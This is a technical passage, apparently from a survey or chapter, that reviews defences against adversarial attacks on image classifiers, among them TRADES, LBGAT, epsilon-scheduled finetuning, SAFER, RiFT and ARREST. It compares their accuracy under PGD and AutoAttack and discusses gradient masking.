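Jeddi and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, although it had appeared earlier the same year. They assumed that a model robust to PGD is robust to every gradient-based attack, which Croce and Hein's results contradict. Nothing about the method suggests gradient masking in particular, but the size of its lead under a stronger attack is unknown.

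A better starting network helped. On ImageNet, Jeddi and colleagues also finetuned a ResNet-50 that other researchers had pretrained on about a billion weakly labelled images. It reached 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy, both higher than adversarial training from scratch, although the finetuning used only the ordinary ImageNet training set. On CIFAR-10, half a million extra images in the first stage raised clean accuracy by only 0.3 points and robust accuracy by 1.1 points. At least on ImageNet, then, a network keeps much of what it learns from clean data after ten epochs of adversarial finetuning.

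### Finetuning on a new task

Jeddi and colleagues finetuned each network on the task it had already learned. More often, a user downloads a general-purpose network and wants to adapt it to new classes and make it robust at the same time. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, tried this with six ordinary pretrained networks on five datasets, covering general objects (Caltech-256), birds, dogs, cars and aircraft. They replaced each network's classifier with a randomly initialised one and trained all the weights for 50 epochs on adversarial images with a fixed perturbation budget.

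The results were often very poor. With the Swin vision transformer and a budget of 4/255, clean accuracy was 79.97% on Caltech-256 but only 7.70% on the aircraft dataset, which has 100 similar-looking classes. Even a budget of 1/255 could lower clean accuracy by up to 14 points compared with finetuning on clean images. Ngnawé and colleagues call this suboptimal transfer.

They traced the poor result to a delay in learning the new task. A network finetuned on clean images improves from the first epoch. With adversarial finetuning at a fixed budget of 4/255, improvement began only around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on cars and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9. That does not prove that the delay causes the poor result, since a harder task could produce both.

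Their remedy, epsilon-scheduling, starts with no perturbation and raises the budget gradually. At epoch $t$ the training budget is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\varepsilon_{\text{goal}}\times\begin{cases}0 & t<12\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-12}{25} & 12\le t<37\\[4pt] 1 & t\ge 37.\end{cases}$$

With a goal of 8/255, the network is trained only on clean images before epoch 12. The budget is 3.2/255 at epoch 22 and the full 8/255 from epoch 37. The accuracies below are for a goal of 4/255, with robust accuracy measured by a ten-step version of AutoAttack's automatic PGD attack. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, used here with weights from CLIP training.

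| Network and dataset | Clean, fixed budget | Robust, fixed budget | Clean, scheduled | Robust, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, Caltech-256 | 79.97% | 57.16% | 85.43% | 56.39% |
| Swin, aircraft | 7.70% | 4.80% | 73.80% | 32.00% |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-256 | 67.47% | 40.02% | 76.55% | 34.74% |
| ResNet-50, cars | 4.20% | 2.90% | 70.00% | 19.30% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, Caltech-256 | 61.76% | 42.13% | 81.19% | 52.68% |
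| CLIP ConvNeXt, cars | 2.80% | 1.60% | 90.90% | 74.10% |

Scheduling raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and dataset. It raised robust accuracy in 21 of them at this budget, and in nearly all at 8/255, where a fixed budget usually failed outright. The largest gains came where the fixed budget had failed. Where it already worked, as with Swin and ResNet-50 on Caltech-256, the gain in clean accuracy mostly came with some loss of robustness.

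Two aspects of the experiments support these figures. Ngnawé and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay for the fixed budget and reused them for the schedule, so any advantage from tuning favoured the fixed-budget baseline. They also ran AutoAttack on four of the scheduled Swin networks, and robust accuracy was at most 1.2 points lower than under the attack that needs less compute.

The gradual increase matters as much as the clean start. With Swin on the cars dataset, switching from clean images straight to a budget of 4/255 at epoch 12 reduced clean accuracy to 1.90%, and it never recovered. The standard schedule gave 84.70% clean and 43.20% robust accuracy. Raising the budget steadily from the first epoch to the last, with no clean phase, gave 82.30% and 40.30%. Five clean epochs followed by an increase until epoch 25 did better on this dataset than the standard schedule,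 with lower clean accuracy (81.10%) but higher robust accuracy (48.60%).

The collapse at epoch 12 is surprising given Jeddi and colleagues' results, because they also switch from clean images to the full budget in one step. Their low initial learning rate may explain the difference. Ngnawé and colleagues used a rate that rises briefly and then declines slowly over the 50 epochs, so it would still have been near its peak at epoch 12. However, they did not test restarting from a low rate at the switch, and the two studies also use different networks and tasks.

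To compare methods, Ngnawé and colleagues also introduced expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the goal. It improved in all 30 combinations at both goals, but it overlaps with the Sum of clean and robust accuracy. If accuracy falls in a straight line as the budget grows, expected robustness is exactly half the Sum. For the scheduled Swin network on aircraft, half the Sum is 52.9 and expected robustness is 53.75. A method can therefore score well on expected robustness by gaining clean accuracy alone.

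Scheduling lets a non-robust network learn the task, but leaves it much less robust than a network that starts out robust. Ngnawé and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks that had already undergone adversarial training on ImageNet. A robust ConvNeXt, finetuned on aircraft at a fixed 4/255, reached 78.30% clean and 62.00% robust accuracy. An ordinary ConvNeXt finetuned with scheduling reached almost the same clean accuracy, 78.40%, but only 38.00% robust accuracy, although it had been pretrained on more images.

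### Robustness during clean finetuning

The schedule begins with clean images only, and Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, measured what that kind of training does to robustness. They finetuned a vision transformer without any adversarial images, using seven strategies and six datasets, and attacked it at short intervals along the way with 15-step PGD at 1/255. (They used the sixth dataset only for tests on unfamiliar styles of image, such as sketches.)

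Robust accuracy rose at first along with clean accuracy, then fell. On Caltech-256 it peaked at about 25% after some 400 updates and had declined to about 10% by the end, while clean accuracy reached roughly 90% within 1,000 updates. Li and colleagues think the network first adapts general features to the new classes and later learns fragile features that raise clean accuracy a little further. These networks were undefended and the attack was very weak, so the figures provide little direct evidence about adversarial finetuning. They do suggest that a long clean phase lowers robust accuracy. The ablation of epsilon-scheduling also suggests this, since robust accuracy on cars fell from 43.20% to 39.50% with 25 clean epochs instead of 12.

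Of the seven strategies, full finetuning changes all the weights, linear probing changes only the final classifier, and the other five change or add a small number of parameters inside the network. Li and colleagues recorded clean and robust accuracy throughout each run, kept the best combinations, and scored each strategy by the area under the resulting curve. BitFit, which changes only the bias terms, scored highest on CIFAR-10, at 0.21, compared with 0.11 for full finetuning and 0.06 for linear probing. On the harder bird dataset, Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules, scored highest, at 0.15, compared with 0.09 for full finetuning and 0.08 for linear probing.

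Li and colleagues conclude that changing intermediate layers, such as those near the attention mechanism, works better than changing everything or only the edges of the network. Their scores only partly support this. Adapter also inserts modules in the middle of the network, yet on Caltech-256 it scored 0.21, below both full finetuning (0.26) and linear probing (0.24). The choice of which weights to change clearly affects the result, but their location in the network does not reliably predict it.

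### Choosing layers by their sharpness

*SAFER* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses measurements to choose which layers to finetune on adversarial images. It starts from a vision transformer that has already had about 50 epochs of ordinary adversarial training, so the aim is to repair robust overfitting, not to make a standard network robust.

They look for layers where a small change in the weights would greatly increase the adversarial loss. Researchers call such a loss sharp, and theory links sharpness to a larger gap between training and test performance. For the weights $w_i$ of layer $i$, with all other layers frozen, the sharpness is

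$$\gamma_i=\sum_x\Big[\max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho}L_{\text{adv}}(w_i+e,x)-L_{\text{adv}}(w_i,x)\Big]\;\approx\;\rho\sum_x\big\|\nabla_{w_i}L_{\text{adv}}(w_i,x)\big\|_2 .$$

The approximation treats the loss as linear over a short distance. The change of length $\rho$ that raises the loss most then points along the gradient, and it raises the loss by $\rho$ times the gradient's length. A single backward pass computes the gradient for every layer.

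SAFER selects roughly the sharpest 5% of layers and freezes the rest. At each step, it moves the selected weights a short way in the direction that most increases the adversarial loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This procedure, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), favours weights for which nearby weights also have a low loss. SAFER measures the layers' sharpness again every ten epochs. The ranking depends on the architecture but very little on the dataset.

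The following results are for DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75.46% | 48.10% | 43.62% |
| Adversarial training with SAM on all layers | 77.12% | 54.45% | 45.12% |
| SAFER with randomly chosen layers | 79.15% | 65.46% | 45.38% |
| SAFER | 82.36% | 68.50% | 50.12% |

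SAFER's gain of 20 points under PGD shrinks to 6.5 under AutoAttack. Accuracy is 18 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD for SAFER, but less than 5 points lower for adversarial training, so PGD badly overestimates SAFER's robustness. Gopal and colleagues argue that SAFER does not mask gradients, because attacks computed on another network did less damage than attacks computed on the target itself. That is true when both attacks are of the same kind, but adversarial images that AutoAttack computed on a different transformer, DeiT-S, reduced DeiT-Ti's accuracy to 52.28%. This is lower than its accuracy under PGD with full access to DeiT-Ti's gradients, which is a typical symptom of gradient masking.

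The method still does better under AutoAttack, and the choice of layers matters. Applying SAM to random layers does no better than applying it to every layer, while applying it to the sharpest layers adds almost five points. On Swin-B, a larger transformer, the PGD and AutoAttack figures are much closer (53.65% and 52.00%), so the masking is not a general feature of SAFER.

### Starting from a robust network

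Robust critical finetuning (RiFT) reverses the order of training. In *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) start with an adversarially trained network and finetune a single layer on clean images to recover some clean accuracy. They reason that some layers contribute little to robustness, so changing them is safe.

The measure they use is closely related to SAFER's sharpness. The robust criticality of layer $i$ is the largest increase in adversarial loss that an allowed change to that layer's weights $\theta_i$ can cause:

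$$\mathrm{MRC}_i=\max_{\|\Delta\theta_i\|_2\le 0.1\|\theta_i\|_2}\mathcal R(\theta+\Delta\theta_i)-\mathcal R(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the adversarial loss over the dataset. The limit is a tenth of the layer's own weight norm, which makes layers of different scale comparable. SAFER finetunes the layers with the highest sharpness on adversarial images, whereas RiFT finetunes the layer with the lowest criticality on clean ones.

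1. Generate adversarial images for the trained network with ten-step PGD and keep them fixed. For each layer in turn, raise the loss on them by gradient ascent on that layer's weights, within the limit.
2. Freeze everything except the layer with the smallest increase, and finetune that layer on clean images.
3. Mix the old and new weights as $(1-\alpha)\theta_{\text{AT}}+\alpha\theta_{\text{FT}}$, and choose the $\alpha$ that gives the most clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy.

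Zhu and colleagues prove that finetuning within the limit cannot raise the adversarial loss by more than $\mathrm{MRC}_i$. The guarantee is weaker in practice because step 1 keeps the adversarial images fixed while the weights change, so it only approximates the maximum from below. This makes step 3 an important safeguard.

Across three convolutional networks and three datasets, RiFT raised clean accuracy by around 1.5 points and left robust accuracy unchanged or slightly higher. This recovers a small part of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, which is about eight points for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, finetuning any layer raised clean accuracy, but only finetuning the least critical layer preserved robustness. Moving that layer's weights a short way towards their finetuned values even raised robust accuracy by about 0.3 points. Zhu and colleagues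 take this as evidence against the view of Tsipras and colleagues that accurate and robust classifiers need fundamentally different features, but a gain of 0.3 points in one network is weak support for such a broad claim.

Gopal and colleagues later reran RiFT on CIFAR-10 and got less favourable results. Under 20-step PGD, it raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 53.63% to 54.65% but lowered WideResNet-34-10's from 57.40% to 55.01% and the DeiT-Ti transformer's from 48.10% to 44.32%. However, Gopal and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and a more cautious choice of $\alpha$ might have avoided some of these losses.

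## TRADES and LBGAT: regularising a network's outputs

A loss term can specify what should stay the same as a network trains, whereas a low learning rate or a frozen layer only limits how much the network changes. The simplest such terms act on the network's outputs. Some train a network to give similar outputs for a clean image and its adversarial version, while others train a robust network to reproduce the outputs of a standardly trained one. Researchers developed both kinds mainly for training from random weights, and later adapted them to hidden layers and to finetuning.

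### Adversarial logit pairing

In ordinary adversarial training, an altered picture of a cat has the label "cat", but nothing in the loss indicates that it is closer to the original picture than to any other cat. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added that information as a penalty on the distance between the two vectors of logits:

$$L_{\text{ALP}}=L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda\,\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2^2 ,$$

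where $x'$ is the adversarial version of $x$, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the classification loss on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. On ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, training on the mixture alone gave 3.9% robust accuracy, and pairing raised it to 27.9%. The attacks took at most ten steps. They were also targeted, meaning that they aimed for one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error at all.

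Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) soon refuted the claim in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, by attacking an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered the network's accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual test images and found that pairing sometimes made it bumpier. PGD then needed more steps to find adversarial examples, but they still existed.

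Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. The released network had also learned to classify from clean images only, but they mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested that combination in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), using 400-step PGD from 100 random starts. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class reduced version of ImageNet, pairing raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered its clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%. They used 1,000 test images, so the robust accuracy gain is two images. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, pairing raised robust accuracy from 7.3% to 10.5% when half the training images were adversarial, but lowered it from 6.7% to 6.4% when all of them were.

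Kannan and colleagues had also proposed logit squeezing, which penalises large logits and needs no adversarial images, but it did much worse than pairing. On handwritten digits, a squeezed network had 70.6% accuracy under the usual 40-step PGD, which Mosbach and colleagues reduced to 5.0% with larger steps and 10,000 random starts. Pairing may therefore add a little robustness to adversarial training, but most of the gain originally reported came from testing with weak attacks.

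### The TRADES loss

TRADES also compares a network's outputs on $x$ and $x'$, but derives its penalty from an analysis of robust error. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into clean error, where the network misclassifies the clean image, and boundary error, where it classifies the clean image correctly but a decision boundary lies within the perturbation budget. A TRADES network with 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy has a robust error of 46.92%, of which 15.08 points are clean error and 31.84 are boundary error.

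The loss has one term for each part:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}}=-\log p_y(x)\;+\;\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities, $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct class, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal. Zhang and colleagues write $1/\lambda$ for $\beta$ and allow the arguments of the divergence in either order. For two classes, they prove that a loss of this form gives an upper bound on how far robust error exceeds the lowest possible clean error. Their extension to more than two classes is heuristic.

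Adversarial logit pairing generates adversarial images by raising the loss on the correct label, whereas TRADES generates them by making the output probabilities differ as much as possible from those of the clean image, whatever the label. The divergence between the two outputs and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the search has to start from a slightly noisy copy.

The following example shows what $\beta$ controls. Two networks classify the same image in a two-class problem, and the table gives the probability each assigns to the correct class.

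| | Clean image | Adversarial image | Label term | KL term | Loss, β = 1 | Loss, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.332 | 1.463 |
| Network B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.357 | 0.022 | 0.378 | 0.486 |

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the adversarial image, so both networks have the same loss, $-\log 0.6=0.511$. Under TRADES, A has the lower loss at $\beta=1$ and B has the lower loss at $\beta=6$, with a tie near $\beta=1.2$. B is no better than A on the adversarial image, and its loss is lower at $\beta=6$ only because it is less confident on the clean one. A large $\beta$ can therefore reduce clean accuracy without making the network more robust on a particular image. In the limit, a network could avoid the penalty by giving every image the same probabilities.

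A larger $\beta$ increases robustness, but with diminishing returns. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a range of $\beta$ values and measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| β | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by another 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by more than 5. The common setting for WideResNet-34-10 is $\beta=6$.

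Because the KL term needs no label, TRADES can also use unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version in which a frozen standard network labels these images. The frozen network also supplies the target probabilities for the robust network's outputs on adversarial versions of the images.

### LBGAT: guidance from a standard network

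Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, use a second network for every training image. In LBGAT, a standard network $s$ receives the clean image $x$, and a robust network $f$ receives the adversarial image $x'$, which PGD generates against $f$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{LBGAT}}=\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x'),\,s(x)\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(s(x),\,y\big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the logits and CE is the cross-entropy with the correct label.

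Only the standard network is trained with a classification loss. The robust network learns the classes, and which of them resemble each other, entirely by matching the standard network's logits, as in distillation. Cui and colleagues expect this to discourage gross errors under attack, such as confidently labelling a dog as a truck.

The robust network classifies clean images well even though it does not train on them. Cui and colleagues explain that the clean image lies at the centre of the region the attacker searches, and that the loss should be lower for the clean image than for the adversarial one. If the network gives the right output for the hardest image in the region, it should also give it for the clean image.

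Both networks start from random weights and learn together. The squared difference also changes the standard network, moving it towards outputs that the robust network can reproduce under attack. Cui and colleagues compared this with BGAT, in which the standard network is trained in advance and then frozen. On CIFAR-100, BGAT had 71.27% clean accuracy and 28.70% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 70.03% and 33.01% for LBGAT. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 89.06% and 56.75% for BGAT and 88.22% and 57.55% for LBGAT. A frozen guide seems to preserve slightly more clean accuracy but give less robustness. Freezing may not be the only cause, though, because the frozen guide was an ensemble of two large networks and the learning one was a ResNet-18.

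Two further tests support the design. On CIFAR-10, giving the robust network its own classification loss hardly changed clean accuracy (88.35%) but lowered robust accuracy from 57.55% to 55.50%. On CIFAR-100, making the two networks share their convolutional weights, with separate batch normalisation, lowered clean accuracy from 70.03% to 64.89% and AutoAttack accuracy from 27.05% to 24.02%. Sharing weights in this way had worked for AdvProp, but AdvProp was not a defence.

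Suzuki and colleagues collected AutoAttack results for WideResNet-34-10 from several sources, including their own tests of published networks. TRADES uses $\beta=6$.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 59.59% | 22.86% |
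| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 56.50% | 26.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | LBGAT | 70.25% | 26.73% |

On CIFAR-100, LBGAT is almost 14 points more accurate than TRADES on clean images, while their robust accuracy differs by only 0.14 points. On CIFAR-10, LBGAT's advantage in clean accuracy is only 3.3 points. This may be because information about similar classes is more useful when there are more classes and fewer training images of each.

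It is unclear whether LBGAT or TRADES is more robust on CIFAR-10. Cui and colleagues' own AutoAttack figures reverse the order, with 52.86% for LBGAT and 52.64% for TRADES at a budget of 0.031 (just below 8/255). They also added the TRADES penalty to LBGAT with a weight of 6. On CIFAR-100, this raised AutoAttack accuracy by 2.3 points but lowered clean accuracy by 9.6. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy rose by 0.3 points and clean accuracy fell by 6.2. Most of LBGAT's advantage in clean accuracy therefore depends on leaving the penalty out.

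### Guidance by attention maps

A guide can also supply information from inside the network without fixing every activation. In *AGKD-BML*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2021) observe that an attack shifts the part of the image to which a network responds most strongly, so they use a frozen network trained on clean images to guide where the robust network responds.

The last convolutional layer produces a stack of $C$ grids, one per channel, and each grid records how strongly a feature is present at each position in the image. An attention map collapses the stack into a single grid. Wang and colleagues average over the channels, while the normalised version that Suzuki and colleagues used in their comparison is

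$$\mathrm{AT}(A)=\frac{F(A)}{\|F(A)\|_2},\qquad F(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{C}|A_i| ,$$

where $A_i$ is the grid for channel $i$. The loss penalises the distance between the robust network's map for $x'$ and the frozen network's map for $x$. If there are two channels and two positions, with $A_1=(3,0)$ and $A_2=(0,4)$, then $F(A)=(3,4)$ and the map is $(0.6,0.8)$. Swapping the two channels gives the same map, so attention guidance constrains where the network responds but not which features it finds there.

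The full method adds a second component, bidirectional metric learning. It attacks an image towards the class the network most easily confuses it with, and attacks an image of that class towards the first image's class. A further penalty keeps the first adversarial image closer to its clean original than to the second adversarial image, measured at the penultimate layer.

On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 trained using AGKD-BML with seven-step attacks reached 86.25% clean accuracy and 50.59% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is close to that of ordinary adversarial training, so nearly all the benefit is in robustness. A version trained with two-step attacks looked far better under 20-step PGD, at 71.02%, but its accuracy fell to 37.07% under AutoAttack. This 34-point gap suggests that the two-step version masks gradients. Wang and colleagues had argued that it did not, partly because more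 PGD steps lowered its accuracy and a gradient-free attack did less damage than PGD.

That gap also weakens their ablation, which used the two-step version. Under 20-step PGD, attention guidance alone gave 65.93%, metric learning alone 60.51% and both together 71.02%. How much each component contributes under a reliable attack is unknown.

### What matching outputs leaves undetermined

Output guidance leaves most movement in a hidden layer unrestricted, and a small example shows how that can matter. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the classifier computes

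$$z_1=h_1+h_2,\qquad z_2=2 .$$

For a training image of class 1, the reference network has the hidden vector $h=(3,1)$ and the robust network has $h=(1,3)$. Both produce the logits $(4,2)$, so the output penalty is zero. The cosine distance between the hidden vectors is $1-6/10=0.4$ and the Euclidean distance is 2.83, so a representation constraint would penalise the difference.

Differences in the two networks' hidden units would not affect accuracy if their logits were equal for every possible image, but training compares the networks only on training images and the attacks found for those images. Suppose a new image of class 1 activates the first unit as before but leaves the second at zero. The reference network's logits are then $(3,2)$, which is correct, and the robust network's are $(1,2)$, which is wrong. Experiments are needed to determine whether such differences matter in trained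 networks, since a constraint on hidden units may equally preserve features that an attacker can exploit.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this freedom mathematically in two-layer linear networks and by simulation in nonlinear ones. They found that networks can have similar functions without similar representations, and similar representations without similar functions. Networks that tolerate random noise in their weights have less freedom, however, and must use representations specific to the task. (Tolerance to weight noise is a different property from adversarial robustness.)

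Matching probabilities, as TRADES does, restricts a network even less than matching logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and Kannan and colleagues thought this might be one reason their squared penalty worked better than a KL penalty on handwritten digits. Large differences in logits can also have little effect on the probabilities when one label's probability is close to 1. In a construction in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), the divergence between two models' outputs goes to zero as the probability both assign to the same label approaches 1.

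Output guidance is loose enough to work between networks of different shapes. LBGAT's ResNet-18 guide has 512 units in its penultimate layer and the WideResNet-34-10 it guides has 640, so one hidden vector cannot be subtracted from the other. In finetuning, the two networks' units correspond one to one at the start, so this subtraction is possible. Kannan and colleagues suggested in 2018 that pairing intermediate features might be useful. Waseda and colleagues later did this within one network in AR-AT, an asymmetric relative of TRADES, and Suzuki and colleagues compared logits, attention maps and representations as guides in adversarial finetuning.

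## ARREST: finetuning with a constraint on the penultimate layer

ARREST (adversarial finetuning with representation constraint) applies the guidance to a network's last hidden layer instead of its outputs. Suzuki and colleagues finetune an image classifier that has had standard training on adversarial images for 20 epochs. They add a penalty when the classifier's penultimate activations point in a different direction from those of a frozen copy of the original. They also use noisy replay, which replaces an image's adversarial version with a randomly noised one if the network's representation of that image has moved too far.

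### The algorithm step by step

The first stage is 100 epochs of standard training, which produces the weights $\theta_s$. The second stage trains a new set of weights, $\theta_r$.

1. Set $\theta_r$ equal to $\theta_s$, and keep a frozen copy of $\theta_s$ as the reference model.
2. Draw a batch of 128 training images.
3. Pass each clean image $x$ through both networks and measure the representation drift, $a=d\big(h(x;\theta_r),\,h(x;\theta_s)\big)$.
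4. Choose a perturbation $\Delta$ for each image. If $a\le\tau$, run ten steps of PGD with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. If $a>\tau$, change each colour value by a random amount between $-8/255$ and $8/255$ instead.
5. Compute the loss for each image,

$$L=\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\Delta;\theta_r),\,y\big)+\lambda\,d\big(h(x+\Delta;\theta_r),\,h(x;\theta_s)\big),\qquad \lambda=50 .$$

6. Average the loss over the batch, update $\theta_r$, and return to step 2.

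The function $d$ is the cosine distance with the absolute value of the cosine, $1-|u\cdot v|/(\|u\|_2\|v\|_2)$, which Suzuki and colleagues call the angular distance. They write the threshold as $\tau=1-\cos\varphi$, so the angle $\varphi$ is how far a clean image's representation may rotate before replay starts. The second term of the loss is their representation-guided knowledge distillation, called the distance penalty below.

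Suzuki and colleagues use noisy replay only in the first ten epochs, to sacrifice as little robustness as possible. From the eleventh epoch on, every image gets a PGD perturbation. The learning rate is 0.025 while replay is active, a quarter of the initial rate in standard training. It drops to 0.02 at epoch 11 and then halves every two epochs.

The representation comes from just before global pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image. In the usual CIFAR version of WideResNet-34-10, this layer holds 640 features on an 8 × 8 grid, or 40,960 numbers, which pooling reduces to 640. Two different grids with the same averages give the same logits, but the distance penalty between them is still nonzero. The penalty therefore constrains where in the image a feature appears as well as how strongly.

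Steps 3 and 5 measure two different distances. Drift is the distance between the two networks' representations of the same clean image. The penalty uses the distance between the new network's representation of the perturbed image and the reference model's representation of the clean one. It limits drift only indirectly, through the triangle inequality for angles. If the new network's representation of the perturbed image is 25° from the reference representation and 10° from its own representation of the clean image, drift is at most 35°.

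A single penalty can serve both clean accuracy and robustness. If it reached zero, $h(x+\delta;\theta_r)$ would point in the same direction as $h(x;\theta_s)$ for every allowed perturbation $\delta$. With the reference model's own final layer, and ignoring that layer's bias terms, the network would then give every perturbed image the label that the reference model gives the clean one, so it would have the accuracy of standard training even under attack. A real network falls well short of this, partly because an attacker can easily change some of the features that the reference model uses.

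The second stage takes fairly little compute. Ten PGD steps and one update require about 11 forward and backward passes per image, so 20 epochs use about as much compute as 220 epochs of standard training. The first stage and the extra forward passes for the reference model and the drift check bring the total to the equivalent of about 330 standard epochs. Adversarial training for 100 epochs with the same attack would take the equivalent of about 1,100.

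### A worked batch

At $\varphi=30°$, the threshold is $\tau=1-\cos30°\approx0.134$. The example batch has two images, a cat and a dog. Finetuning has so far turned the network's representation of the clean cat by 20° and that of the clean dog by 35°. The angles after perturbation and the probabilities in the table are assumed, plausible values.

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Turn of the clean representation | 20° | 35° |
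| Drift $a$ | 0.060 | 0.181 |
| Perturbation | PGD | random noise |
| Angle between perturbed image and reference (assumed) | 40° | 36° |
| Distance | 0.234 | 0.191 |
| 50 × distance | 11.70 | 9.55 |
| Probability of the correct class (assumed) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Loss | 12.39 | 9.65 |

The batch loss is the average, 11.02. The cat's drift is below the threshold, so the network trains on its adversarial version as usual. The dog's drift is above the threshold, so for this update the network trains on a noised version of the image instead of an adversarial one. Because a noised image is nearly a clean one, the penalty on it pulls the clean representation back almost directly.

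With a weight of 50, the penalty is much larger than the cross-entropy, which would be only 2.30 for a network that gave all ten classes equal probability. However, training depends on how quickly the penalty changes, and it is nearly flat at small angles. The penalty is 0.76 at 10°, 3.02 at 20° and 11.70 at 40°, so doubling the angle roughly quadruples it.

### Why replay uses noise

In continual learning, a network that learns a new task tends to get worse at an old one. Replay helps prevent this by retraining the network on some of the old data. The old task in ARREST is classifying clean images, so Suzuki and colleagues tried replaying those. Clean accuracy stayed high, but robust accuracy did not improve during finetuning.

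They attribute the failure to the distribution mismatch. They argue that mixing clean and adversarial inputs makes optimisation difficult, and that the network learns suitable representations only of the clean ones. They believe random noise avoids this problem because noised images lie between clean and adversarial ones. As evidence, they passed clean, noised and adversarial versions of 100 test images of dogs through the standard network and plotted the representations in two dimensions. The noised images lay close to the clean ones, shifted slightly towards the adversarial ones.

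This explanation is incomplete. Tsipras and colleagues trained on batches that were half clean and half adversarial, and their network reached 37.56% robust accuracy at 8/255, so clean images in the batch do not by themselves prevent a network from becoming robust. Unlike ordinary mixing, replay selects images by their drift, so it removes the attack from the images whose representations adversarial finetuning has changed most. That could keep a network near its starting point, because each move towards robustness would trigger clean inputs that undo it. But replay with noise has the same feedback, and noised images are almost clean, so it is still unclear why noise works and clean images fail completely. Knowing what share of images each version of replay switched would help to settle this, but Suzuki and colleagues do not report it.

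### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The main comparison uses WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack at 8/255 and $\varphi=30°$. LBGAT trains a robust network from scratch to match the logits of a standard one.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% | 131.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.18% | 140.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | ARREST | 90.24% | 50.20% | 140.44 |
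| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 59.59% | 22.86% | 82.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | LBGAT | 70.25% | 26.73% | 96.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | ARREST | 73.05% | 24.32% | 97.37 |

ARREST has higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images, adversarial training makes 823 more errors than standard training, and ARREST makes 310 fewer errors than adversarial training. ARREST therefore recovers less than half of the lost accuracy, and Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that they have not eliminated the trade-off. The gain in clean accuracy is much larger on CIFAR-100, at 13.5 points, but robust accuracy rises by only 1.5 points.

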